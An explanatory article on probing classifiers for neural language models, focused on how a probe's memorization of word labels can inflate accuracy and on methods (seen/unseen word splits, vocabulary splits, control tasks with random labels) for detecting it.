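# Choosing a Probing Setup That Does Not Mistake Memorization for Encoded Knowledge

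## What a probe is and how memorization can inflate its score

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its internal activations. A researcher runs text through a trained network, records the activations, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from them. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the researcher usually concludes that the network encodes the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. Researchers now also probe large language models for properties far from grammar. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes to separate prompts that test the model from prompts that resemble real use. It has 480 probes, one for each of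 six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers.

A probe can also score well through memorization, which has little to do with the network. It may learn the labels that words had in its training data and repeat them when the same words appear again. The score alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

### From a sentence to a score

The usual example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns every word in a sentence a grammatical category such as noun, verb or adjective. The category of some words depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list six categories for "back", including adjective in "a back seat" and noun in "the back of the building".

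To probe for part of speech, a researcher needs a corpus in which people have tagged each word. The researcher runs the sentences through the encoder, the network under study, with its weights frozen. At every layer, the encoder produces a representation of each word, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. The researcher picks a layer, pairs each representation with the word's tag from the corpus, and sets some sentences aside for testing. The probe trains on the remaining pairs, and its accuracy is the share of test words it tags correctly.

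In Belinkov's notation, the encoder *f* turns an input *x* into a representation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that representation to a predicted property *z*. The probe's accuracy depends on *f*, *g* and the labelled data, so high accuracy does not necessarily reflect a property of the encoder.

Most probes are either linear or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the representation, *A* is a matrix with one row of weights per tag, *b* is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP adds at least one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(*W*<sub>2</sub> ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*h*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe learn patterns that no weighted sum of the entries of *h* can express.

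A word type is a distinct word, and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types. A static representation is the same for every token of a type. A contextual representation depends on the surrounding text, so "back" gets a different vector in each sentence. Older word vectors such as word2vec are static, while the layers of language models such as BERT produce contextual ones.

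Researchers agree less on what a good score shows than on how to run a probe. Belinkov notes that they take a good score as a sign that the representation is of good quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable, often without defining those words, and a poor score as a sign that the property is missing or unusable. For comparison, many researchers also probe an untrained encoder, a network of the same architecture with random weights that has learned nothing about grammar. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that an untrained encoder came within 3 percentage points of their best trained encoder on part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, so most of the score evidently came from something other than learned grammar.

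### Reading an abstraction or looking up a word

Suppose a probe correctly labels "gazebo" as a noun in a test sentence. The encoder may place nouns together in some region of its vector space, and the probe may have found that region. It would then label "pergola" correctly too, even if "pergola" never occurred in its training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) calls this generalization, and it is what the researcher hopes for. Alternatively, the vector may only identify the word as "gazebo", and the probe may have learned the label "noun" for that particular word during training. In this second case, called memorization, the grammatical information comes from the annotated corpus rather than the encoder.

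A real probe can mix memorization with knowledge encoded in the representation. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives a toy example in which linguists give a small language three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the encoder produces only two symbols and does not distinguish R from S. If the representation also contains word identity, the probe can use it to separate R from S. The probe's output then has all three categories, and a reader of the results would credit the encoder with a distinction it does not make.

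*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to penalizing memorization, because people learn words one at a time and memorization is a normal part of linguistic competence. This is a reason not to treat every use of word identity as a fault. The objection is weaker when the claim is about the encoder, because the probe memorized the labels, not the encoder. If the encoder had itself stored the fact that "gazebo" is a noun, it would presumably represent the word much as it represents other nouns, and a probe could identify it as a noun without having seen "gazebo" in training.

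### A lookup table that scores 93%

A lookup table with no access to the encoder can show how accurately memorized labels alone predict tags. The table stores the most frequent tag for each word type in the training sentences and assigns "noun" to every other word. In a hypothetical example, a researcher splits the corpus at random by sentence and tests the table on 1,000 tokens.

| Test tokens | Number | Answer from the table | Correct |
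|---|---|---|---|
| Type occurs in training, always with one tag | 450 | that tag | 450 |
| Type occurs in training, with several tags | 500 | its most frequent tag | 460 |
| Type does not occur in training | 50 | "noun" | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | | 930 |

The table scores 93.0%. Its accuracy is *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d*, where *r* is the share of test tokens whose type occurs in training, *c* is the share of those tokens whose stored tag is right, and *d* is the share of the other tokens for which the default answer is right. Here *r* is 0.95, *c* is 910/950 and *d* is 0.4. If the researcher instead splits the vocabulary so that no test word occurs in training, *r* drops to zero and the score falls to 40%, assuming *d* stays at 0.4.

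If a probe on contextual representations scores 97% on the same 1,000 tokens, it gets 40 more right than the table does, and lookup by word type cannot explain that difference. The score doesn't show how the probe got the other 930 right. The probe may have read the part of speech from each of those vectors, or it may have reproduced the table.

Real figures are close to the invented ones. On the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, Jurafsky and Martin put the accuracy of a table of each word's most frequent tag at about 92%, against 97% for both the best taggers and people. The table does well even though 55% of the tokens belong to ambiguous types, because 86% of types have only one tag and many of the ambiguous ones have one tag that is much more frequent than the others.

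### Overfitting, the encoder's own memory, and learning the task

Memorization in this sense is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted classifier has fitted accidents of its training examples that do not recur, so its test score drops below its training score, and researchers watch for that drop. A stored word label, however, is usually still correct when the word appears in a test sentence. On training sentences with the same mix of words, the invented table would score 910/950, or about 96%, which is only 3 points above its test score and too small a gap to cause concern. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the paper behind the blog post, that the common practice of regularizing a probe to shrink the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to keep it from memorizing.

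Language models also memorize text, which they store in their own weights. This differs from memorization by a probe, which stores labels in the probe's weights, and the encoder need never have seen those labels. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) studies the first kind. It reports that passages a model could reproduce word for word after further training overlapped far more with the rest of the training text than comparable passages the model had not memorized.

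A probe can memorize its training strings even when its purpose is to detect memorization by the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) searches a model's activations for signs that the model has memorized the passage it is processing. A probe trained to separate one memorized string from one control string reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model by learning the tokens in the strings. The remedy was to train the probe on a set of source texts and test it on variants of a text left out of training, so that recognising particular strings no longer helped.

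Hewitt and Liang also ask a broader question, which is whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. If a representation preserves everything about the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn anything that is learnable from the sentence itself. The blog post compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with image recognition because a neural network can classify its pictures. A probe that has learned the task may have learned a general rule that also works on new words, for instance that words ending in "-ly" after a verb tend to be adverbs. Memorization is the crudest way of learning the task, and the only one that fails on new words. Tests on new words can therefore detect memorization, but they don't answer the broader question.

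### Three conditions for the artefact

Memorized labels can raise a probe's test score only if the probe can identify the item from its vector, the probe has enough capacity to store a label for that item, and the item appeared in training with mostly the same label. These conditions organize separate findings and are not a published theorem.

To memorize labels for individual words, a probe must be able to identify each word from its representation. Static representations always allow this because each word type has its own vector. Contextual representations mix in information from other words, but a word's identity often remains surprisingly easy to recover. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map from BERT's layers back to its input vectors, then looked for the nearest input vector in the same sentence. They recovered 93% of tokens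 from the last layer, even though by their gradient-based measure a token's own input accounted for a median of only 10.7% of its final vector. Choosing among the few dozen tokens in a sentence is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave linear probes the harder task of identifying the input token from the whole vocabulary, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy partly recovered after that, then fell again near the output. A probe of fixed design therefore has more chance to memorize at some layers than at others, which complicates any claim that a property "appears" at a certain depth.

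*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that present-day decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, give different final-token vectors for different inputs with probability one, under standard assumptions about initialization and training. The result holds at random initialization as well as after training, so it covers untrained encoders. It guarantees that the information is present, but a small probe may still be unable to extract it, since two vectors may differ by very little.

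**The probe must have enough capacity to memorize.** With 45 tags and vectors of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe has 45,000 weights and 45 offsets, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, the size that Zhang and Bowman used, has more than a million weights. Even a linear classifier on vectors of *n* numbers can reproduce any labelling of *n* + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With static vectors of 1,000 numbers, it can therefore memorize arbitrary tags for about a thousand word types. Contextual vectors make this harder, because each word type then has many vectors and the probe must give all of them the same tag. Hewitt and Liang tested this capacity directly by giving each word type a random label, and found that linear probes can memorize considerably and MLPs can memorize more. An MLP also helps with the first condition, since it can pick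 out word identity where a linear probe cannot.

**Items must recur between the training and test sets.** This recurrence is *r* in the formula, and it depends on how the data is split. For static representations, a researcher can put different words in the two sets. This is harder for contextual representations because they come from whole sentences, and any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* summarizes 2018 experiments by Bisazza and Tump, who found that a probe could predict even a meaningless random feature with high accuracy when the same words occurred in both sets. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the training and test sets had different target words, and probes still reached accuracies of up to about 80% on properties that the encoder's own training task did not require, so stored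 word labels do not explain those scores.

The size of the training set affects two of the conditions in opposite directions. With more sentences, more of the test words have occurred in training. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored 81.8% with 1% of the training sentences, 88.6% with 10% and 89.9% with all of them. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder that had done well fell below the table. They attributed this drop to the probe no longer having enough examples to memorize combinations of neighbouring words. But more sentences also bring more word types, and a probe of fixed size that must fit them all gains more from learning a general rule than from storing a separate entry for each.

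Published measurements show both effects. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* reports that probes did better on words seen in training than on unseen words, and that this gap shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 30,000 sentences. Hewitt and Liang, using their random labels, found that a smaller training set limited memorization in part-of-speech tagging. The results are compatible because comparing seen and unseen words measures how much a probe relies on memorized labels, while random labels measure how many it can memorize.

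## Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words

Comparing a probe's accuracy on words from its training data and on new words is informative only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rudolf Rosa, Tomáš Musil and David Mareček proposed a way to make them alike and tried it on a translation model.

### Why the usual comparison misleads

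After an ordinary split by sentence, test words that also occur in training tend to be common, and the rest tend to be rare. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, note that infrequent words typically belong to open categories such as nouns and verbs. Prepositions and determiners are few and common, so almost all of them appear in any sizeable training set. Seen and unseen words therefore have different mixtures of tags, and some tags are harder to predict than others.

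Encoders also tend to have worse vectors for rare words. Belinkov and colleagues probed two versions of an Arabic-Hebrew translation model for part of speech, one that read whole words and one that read characters. Probe accuracy was 14.3 points higher with the character version overall, and 37.6 points higher on words unseen in training. Accuracy with the word-based version was therefore at most 62.4% on unseen words, compared with 78.2% overall. A researcher with only the word-based results might have blamed this gap on memorization, but switching the encoder's input to characters removed much of it.

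A probe can also score higher on unseen words than on seen ones. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) reports the probe's F<sub>1</sub> score (which combines precision and recall) on seen words minus its score on unseen words for several layers of multilingual BERT, and some of the differences are negative. Memorizing labels should not make a probe worse on the words it memorized, so something else, probably the mixture of words and tags, must have outweighed any memorization in those cases.

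### Two groups from one random split

Rosa, Musil and Mareček avoid the problem by letting the same random process create both groups:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, the "seen sentences" and the "unseen sentences".
2. Train the probe on the seen sentences only.
3. Run the probe on the test set as usual.
4. Count a word as seen if it occurs in the seen sentences and nowhere in the unseen ones. Count it as unseen if it occurs in the unseen sentences and nowhere in the seen ones.
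5. Compute accuracy on the test tokens of each group, and ignore all other tokens.
6. Repeat with new random halves, and pool the results.

Both groups exclude words from any development set used to tune the probe, because tuning exposes the probe to those words indirectly. The pooled accuracy is a micro-average (total correct answers divided by total tested tokens), so repetitions with more tested tokens count for more.

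The unseen half only supplies unseen words that are comparable to the seen ones, and the probe does not train on it. If "pergola" occurs in two training sentences and both land in the seen half, it counts as a seen word. A split with the halves swapped is equally likely, and there it counts as unseen. Over many splits, each word falls into one group as often as the other, so the groups match on average in frequency, tags and vector quality, and differ only in whether the probe trained on the word.

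The seen-unseen gap is the accuracy on seen words minus the accuracy on unseen words. Rosa, Musil and Mareček treat a zero gap as a sign that the probe's accuracy reliably measures the information in the representation. This claim is somewhat too strong, because a probe that has learned the task would also show no gap. A zero gap rules out only word-by-word memorization, and only for the kind of word compared.

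### Which words enter the comparison

A word enters the comparison only if all the training sentences that contain it fall in the same half. Suppose there are *N* training sentences and the word occurs in *k* of them. The first of these *k* sentences lands in the seen half with probability (*N*/2)/*N*, or 1/2. One place in that half is now taken, so the second joins it with probability (*N*/2 − 1)/(*N* − 1), the third with probability (*N*/2 − 2)/(*N* − 2), and so on. The probability that all *k* land in the seen half is the product

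*P*(*k*) = (*N*/2)/*N* × (*N*/2 − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N*/2 − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* + 1).

Every factor after the first is slightly below 1/2, so *P*(*k*) is at most (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, and very close to it when *k* is small compared with *N*. The probability for the unseen half is the same.

For a word in one sentence, *P* is 1/2, and the word always enters one group or the other, provided it also occurs in the test set. For a word in three sentences, *P* is about 1/8, so the word enters the comparison in about one repetition out of four. For a word in ten sentences, *P* is about 1/1,024, so the word enters in about one repetition out of 512 and has a 2% chance of entering at least once in ten repetitions. The approximation overestimates *P* when there are few sentences. With 100 sentences split into two halves of 50, the exact value for *k* = 10 is 0.0006 rather than 0.0010. A word that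 occurs in more than half of the sentences can never enter, because its sentences can't all fall in one half.

Rosa, Musil and Mareček acknowledge this bias and defend part of it. Very frequent words, such as prepositions and pronouns, are hard to keep out of training because sentences chosen to avoid one of them would not be typical of the language. They also expect a network to treat such words as special cases and to abstract most over rare words. They accept that having almost no medium-frequency words, which include many ordinary nouns and verbs, is a shortcoming.

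The defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the encoder has formed an abstraction. It helps less with a published accuracy figure, because most of the tokens behind that figure are common words. A researcher therefore cannot subtract the gap measured on rare words from the overall score.

### A Czech-English translation model

The case study used a Transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) trained to translate Czech into English, with a vocabulary of 25,000 whole words. The probes predicted part of speech, using labels from a Czech treebank, a corpus that linguists have annotated for grammar. One probe was linear and the other an MLP with a hidden layer of 512 units. Each received either the static word embeddings at the encoder's input or the contextual vectors at its output. Rosa, Musil and Mareček trained the probes on between 50 and 30,000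 sentences and repeated every setup ten times.

The two tables give accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. The gaps are in percentage points and can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded accuracies beside them.

**Contextual representations (encoder output)**

| Training sentences | Linear, seen | Linear, unseen | Gap | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | Gap |
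|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.5 ± 3.4 | 87.3 ± 5.6 | 3.3 | 97.7 ± 1.5 | 93.3 ± 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 89.1 ± 1.8 | 86.8 ± 2.0 | 2.3 | 96.2 ± 1.0 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 1.1 | 97.2 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 94.7 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.8 | 0.8 | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 94.9 ± 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 ± 0.5 | 94.9 ± 0.6 | 0.7 | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 95.7 ± 0.8 | 95.5 ± 0.8 | 0.2 | 98.0 ± 0.7 | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 |
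| 30,000 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 0.7 | 1.6 |

**Static representations (word embeddings)**

| Training sentences | Linear, seen | Linear, unseen | Gap | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 ± 0.9 | 74.3 ± 7.6 | 24.1 | 98.5 ± 0.9 | 76.6 ± 6.9 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 2.3 | 19.0 | 97.0 ± 0.7 | 81.4 ± 3.0 | 15.6 |
| 500 | 97.6 ± 0.7 | 80.5 ± 3.2 | 17.1 | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 87.4 ± 1.9 | 10.3 |
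| 1,000 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 82.8 ± 1.5 | 14.2 | 97.7 ± 0.5 | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 1.7 | 11.4 | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.2 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 10.0 | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 30,000 | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 5.4 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 94.2 ± 1.2 | 4.1 |

The gap is much larger for static embeddings than for contextual ones. With 50 sentences, static embeddings give a gap of 24.1 points for the linear probe and 21.8 for the MLP, while no setup with contextual embeddings has a gap above 4.4. With contextual embeddings and 30,000 sentences, the linear probe has no measurable gap and the MLP has a gap of 1.6 points.

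Memorization can reverse a comparison between representations. At all seven training sizes, the MLP does better on seen words with static embeddings than with contextual vectors, usually by less than a point. On unseen words it always does worse with static embeddings, by 16.7 points with 50 training sentences and by 1.9 with 30,000. A researcher who tested only on words from the training data would miss this advantage of contextual vectors and conclude that the static embeddings the encoder takes as input represent part of speech slightly better than its output does.

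### Whether the stronger probe memorizes more

Rosa, Musil and Mareček conclude that the memorization effect is more pronounced with the stronger classifier, the MLP. Their figures support this for contextual vectors, where the MLP has the larger gap at every size. On static embeddings, however, the linear probe has the larger gap at every size. With 50 sentences the two gaps are too noisy to tell apart, but with 1,000 sentences the gap is 14.2 points for the linear probe and 7.9 for the MLP, a difference well beyond the noise.

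*Hidden in the Layers*, a set of seminar slides by Mareček, Libovický and colleagues (2020), repeats the summary. It also gives the MLP's accuracy on static embeddings with 50 sentences as 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen words. In the paper, those are the linear probe's scores, and the MLP's accuracy on unseen words is 76.6%.

On static embeddings, the MLP has a smaller seen-unseen gap than the linear probe because it does much better on unseen words, by 7.0 points with 1,000 sentences. It also matches or beats the linear probe on seen words at every size, so it gives no sign of memorizing less. Perhaps the embeddings group words by part of speech in a way that a linear probe cannot fully separate. The gap grows when a probe stores more labels, but also when it generalizes badly, so it can't be used to rank probes by how much they memorize. Anyone who reports the gap should also report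 both accuracies.

More data also has mixed effects. For the linear probe on static embeddings, it raises accuracy on unseen words from 74.3% to 88.0% but lowers accuracy on seen words from 98.5% to 93.5%, presumably because a small probe cannot store a label for every additional word.

### How much weight the gaps can bear

The smallest training sets give noisy results. If the seen and unseen accuracies vary independently between repetitions, the standard error of the average gap over ten repetitions is roughly the square root of one-tenth of the sum of their variances. For the linear probe on contextual vectors with 50 training sentences, this gives a gap of 3.3 ± 2.1 points, which is not clearly different from zero. With 30,000 sentences, the gap is 0.0 ± 0.2 for the linear probe and 1.6 ± 0.3 for the MLP. These standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because all ten repetitions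 use the same test set and, at the largest size, much of the same training data.

The rows of the tables are also hard to compare because each covers different words. If the two halves together hold 100 sentences, a word that occurs in one sentence out of a hundred will occur about once and will usually enter the comparison. With 1,000 sentences it occurs about ten times and almost never enters, and with 10,000 it has no realistic chance of entering. The smallest setups therefore include fairly common words, while the largest include only rare ones. This change in vocabulary may account for part of the fall in the gap as the setups grow from 50 to 30,000 sentences.

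The same problem limits what the gap of 0.0 can show. At 20 words per sentence, 30,000 sentences contain 600,000 tokens, and a typical word in the comparison accounts for only a few of them. A linear probe has limited capacity, and memorizing such a rare word would barely improve its training accuracy. The probe could still have memorized the labels of a few hundred common words without affecting the gap. The result is therefore good evidence that the probe in this setup did not memorize rare words, but it doesn't show whether the probe memorized common ones.

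The tables also lack a baseline for the tested words. Rare words are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a probe that always answered "noun" might do fairly well on them. Without that probe's score, it is hard to know how much of the 74.3% on unseen static embeddings reflects information in the vectors.

### Subwords and related forms

The Czech model reads whole words, which suits a method that sorts words into seen and unseen. Most current language models split text into subwords, so a word that never occurred in training may consist of pieces that did. Rosa, Musil and Mareček say that their method still applies but detects only memorization of whole words, and they let the researcher decide whether memorized subwords matter.

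Variants of the same word can inflate a probe's accuracy when they appear in both the training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed the output vocabulary of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for categories of meaning such as animals. The model has one weight vector per vocabulary entry, with separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it. With a random split, 37% of the positive test examples had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered median balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, from 0.874 to 0.841 in the fully trained model.

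One category failed completely, which the median does not show. The category of nouns for relations had 24 entries from only 14 words. With variants kept together, its probe scored exactly 0.500 at every stage of the model's training, so whatever accuracy above chance it had under the random split came from variants of words in the probe's training data. In the larger Pythia-1B, the median fell by 0.060. A seen-unseen comparison that treats "dog" and "Dog" as different words would miss this kind of memorization, because the unseen group would benefit from it too. Czech nouns and verbs have many inflected forms, which usually share a part of speech, so the gaps in the Czech study may understate memorization for the same reason.

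The case study covers one language and one translation model, but how easily a probe can identify a word varies by language and layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters to predict a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers and less accurate in later ones, with the smallest decline in large decoder-only models. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25% with depth. A gap measured in one language may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in another.

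### Splitting the vocabulary instead

Two years earlier, Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, dealt with word overlap by splitting the vocabulary rather than the sentences. They studied models that translate French into Italian, German or English, and used linear probes to predict the gender and number of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs. They randomly divided the 30,000-word vocabulary into two sets of 15,000, then trained the probe only on tokens of words in the first set and tested it only on tokens of words in the second. They did this with five random divisions and averaged the results.

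Their reason was that probes predicted a meaningless feature with high accuracy when the same words occurred in the training and test data. They had assigned the feature to a random half of the vocabulary, so guessing would score about 50%, but on static embeddings a linear probe reached 86% and a non-linear one 98%.

With the vocabulary split, static embeddings did no better than always guessing the most common label for gender, number or tense, for both frequent and rare words. Contextual vectors clearly beat that baseline. Bisazza and Tump concluded that the models work out these features from context and do not store them with the word. Static embeddings did better in the Czech study, where the MLP reached 94.2% on unseen words, but that study tested part of speech rather than gender, number or tense.

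The advantage of this method is that it fully includes medium-frequency words, because every word has a 1 in 2 chance of landing in the test set, whether it occurs in one training sentence or in thousands. The weakness, as Rosa, Musil and Mareček point out, is that the withheld words still appear in the training sentences. The probe never trains on their vectors, but it does train on the vectors of neighbouring words, which may contain information about them.

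Contextual vectors do carry traces of neighbouring words. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated thousands of five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and probed the vector of one word for properties of another. They chose the words so that the neighbours' static vectors gave no clue to those properties. In the original GPT, probes could recover the subject's number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing) almost perfectly from any later word. In BERT, probes recovered the subject's gender from other words only about 75% of the time.

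It is less clear whether the traces inflate a probe's accuracy on unseen words. In the French sentence "La pomme est petite" ("The apple is small"), the adjective "petite" is feminine because "pomme" is. If "petite" is a training word and "pomme" a test word, the probe learns to answer "feminine" for a vector that may contain a trace of "pomme", which could help it classify "pomme" later. That would require "pomme" to affect its neighbour's vector and its own in similar ways. Klafka and Ettinger also found that general features of neighbouring words are encoded more robustly than their identity, which makes such a leak less likely but does not rule it out. Rosa, Musil and Mareček raised the objection as something to investigate and did not measure the size of the effect. It casts doubt only on the probe's success with contextual vectors, because static embeddings carry no context.

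Bisazza and Tump report accuracy on withheld words but not the gap between seen and unseen words. A researcher could measure that gap with their design by also testing the probe on new tokens of its training words. The two groups of words would be comparable at every frequency. However, a few very common words could still dominate the accuracy of whichever group they fell into, so the researcher would need to repeat the random division many times or use an average that gives each word equal weight.

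## Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on the same words but with random labels, whereas the seen-unseen gap compares words using their real labels. The random labels carry no information about language, so the second probe can predict them only by recognising each word and recalling its label.

### One random label per word type

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher assigns each word type *v* in the vocabulary a label *C*(*v*), drawn at random from the same 45 tags as the real task. Every token of *v* gets that label, in both the training and test data. If "gazebo" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design on the same representations, with these labels in place of the real ones.

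Hewitt and Liang require control tasks to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type, so what the probe memorizes in training can help on the test set. Randomness means that each type's label is independent of all the others, so the probe can't infer a word's label from those of similar words. Hewitt and Liang draw labels in proportion to each tag's frequency in the corpus, but don't consider the exact distribution crucial.

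Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue that a good probe is selective, scoring high on the real task and low on the control task.

### The highest possible control score

No probe can know the random label of a word that was absent from its training data. Perfect memorization therefore gives an accuracy of

*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*,

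where *r* is again the share of test tokens whose type occurs in training, and *m* is the share of the remaining tokens that a constant guess gets right. This is the earlier formula for the lookup table with *c* equal to 1, because in a control task a word never has more than one label.

In the 1,000-token test example, *r* was 0.95. If the most common label covers 13% of tokens, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 95.7%. The lookup table reaches this ceiling on the control task. On the real tags it scored only 93.0%, mostly because it mislabeled 40 tokens of ambiguous words. Its selectivity is therefore about −2.7 points, so selectivity can be negative.

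The ceiling falls quickly as *r* decreases. If only 60% of test tokens had a type that appeared in the training data, the ceiling would be 65.2%, and a probe that had memorized everything it could would look moderately selective. A control score is therefore hard to interpret unless the ceiling is reported with it.

### What the probes on ELMo scored

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two contextual layers. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper English, and the MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. These are the results for the first contextual layer, in percent, with no regularization.

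| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task, but on the control task the MLPs score more than 20 points higher than the linear probe, which is itself far above chance. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity, as Hewitt and Liang suggest.

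Random labels show how much a probe can memorize, not how much it memorized when it learned the real task. The 26.0 points left after the subtraction are therefore not necessarily the part of the linear probe's accuracy that came from the encoder. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, come close to reading selectivity this way when they describe it as isolating the contribution of the encoder's linguistic knowledge.

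Low control accuracy does not rule out memorization either. Real tags follow regularities, so a probe can learn those and memorize only the exceptions, which takes less capacity than memorizing a random label for every word. The Czech results are a reason for caution because the linear probe on static embeddings had large seen-unseen gaps despite its limited capacity.

Negative selectivity is not, on its own, evidence that the encoder lacks the property. Aduah and Meyer found positive selectivity at every layer of seven language models for five of their six languages, but not for Igbo. They plausibly link this exception to the small amount of Igbo, and of related languages, in the models' training data. However, the lookup table shows that selectivity can also fall below zero when many words have more than one real tag, because the control task doesn't have that ambiguity.

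Control tasks do cover the common words that the seen-unseen gap leaves out. Those words even dominate the score, because control accuracy counts tokens.

### ELMo's layers in opposite order

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained encoder, made by running a random recurrent network over ELMo's static word vectors. The control scores below are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

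| Representation | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real | MLP, control | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With both probes, layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2, but layer 2 has higher selectivity, and by a wider margin. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 has higher accuracy because it is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words more easily and use their identity to predict tags. Under this explanation, the higher accuracy doesn't come from layer 1 encoding grammar better.

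This removes the reason to say that layer 1 represents part of speech better, but it doesn't show that layer 2 does. Layer 2 now ranks higher only because of its control scores. With the linear probe, it is 0.6 points worse than layer 1 on real tags and 6.0 points worse on random labels. A layer can become more selective just by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better. Accuracy on words absent from training would compare the two layers more directly.

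The comparison with the untrained encoder is more convincing. An MLP probe predicts real tags about equally well from layer 2 (97.0%) and the untrained encoder (97.1%), but it memorizes random labels much less well from layer 2 (88.2%, compared with 95.5%). Since word identity is harder to get from layer 2, at least some of that layer's accuracy on real tags probably comes from something the encoder learned, even though the real-tag scores alone suggest that training added nothing.

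### Whether memorization deserves a penalty

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the idea behind selectivity. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag *T* and the representation *R*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average log loss on new data cannot fall below *H*(*T* | *R*), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, whatever its method. On this view word identity is information like any other, and choosing probes by selectivity merely favours probes that are bad at memorizing.

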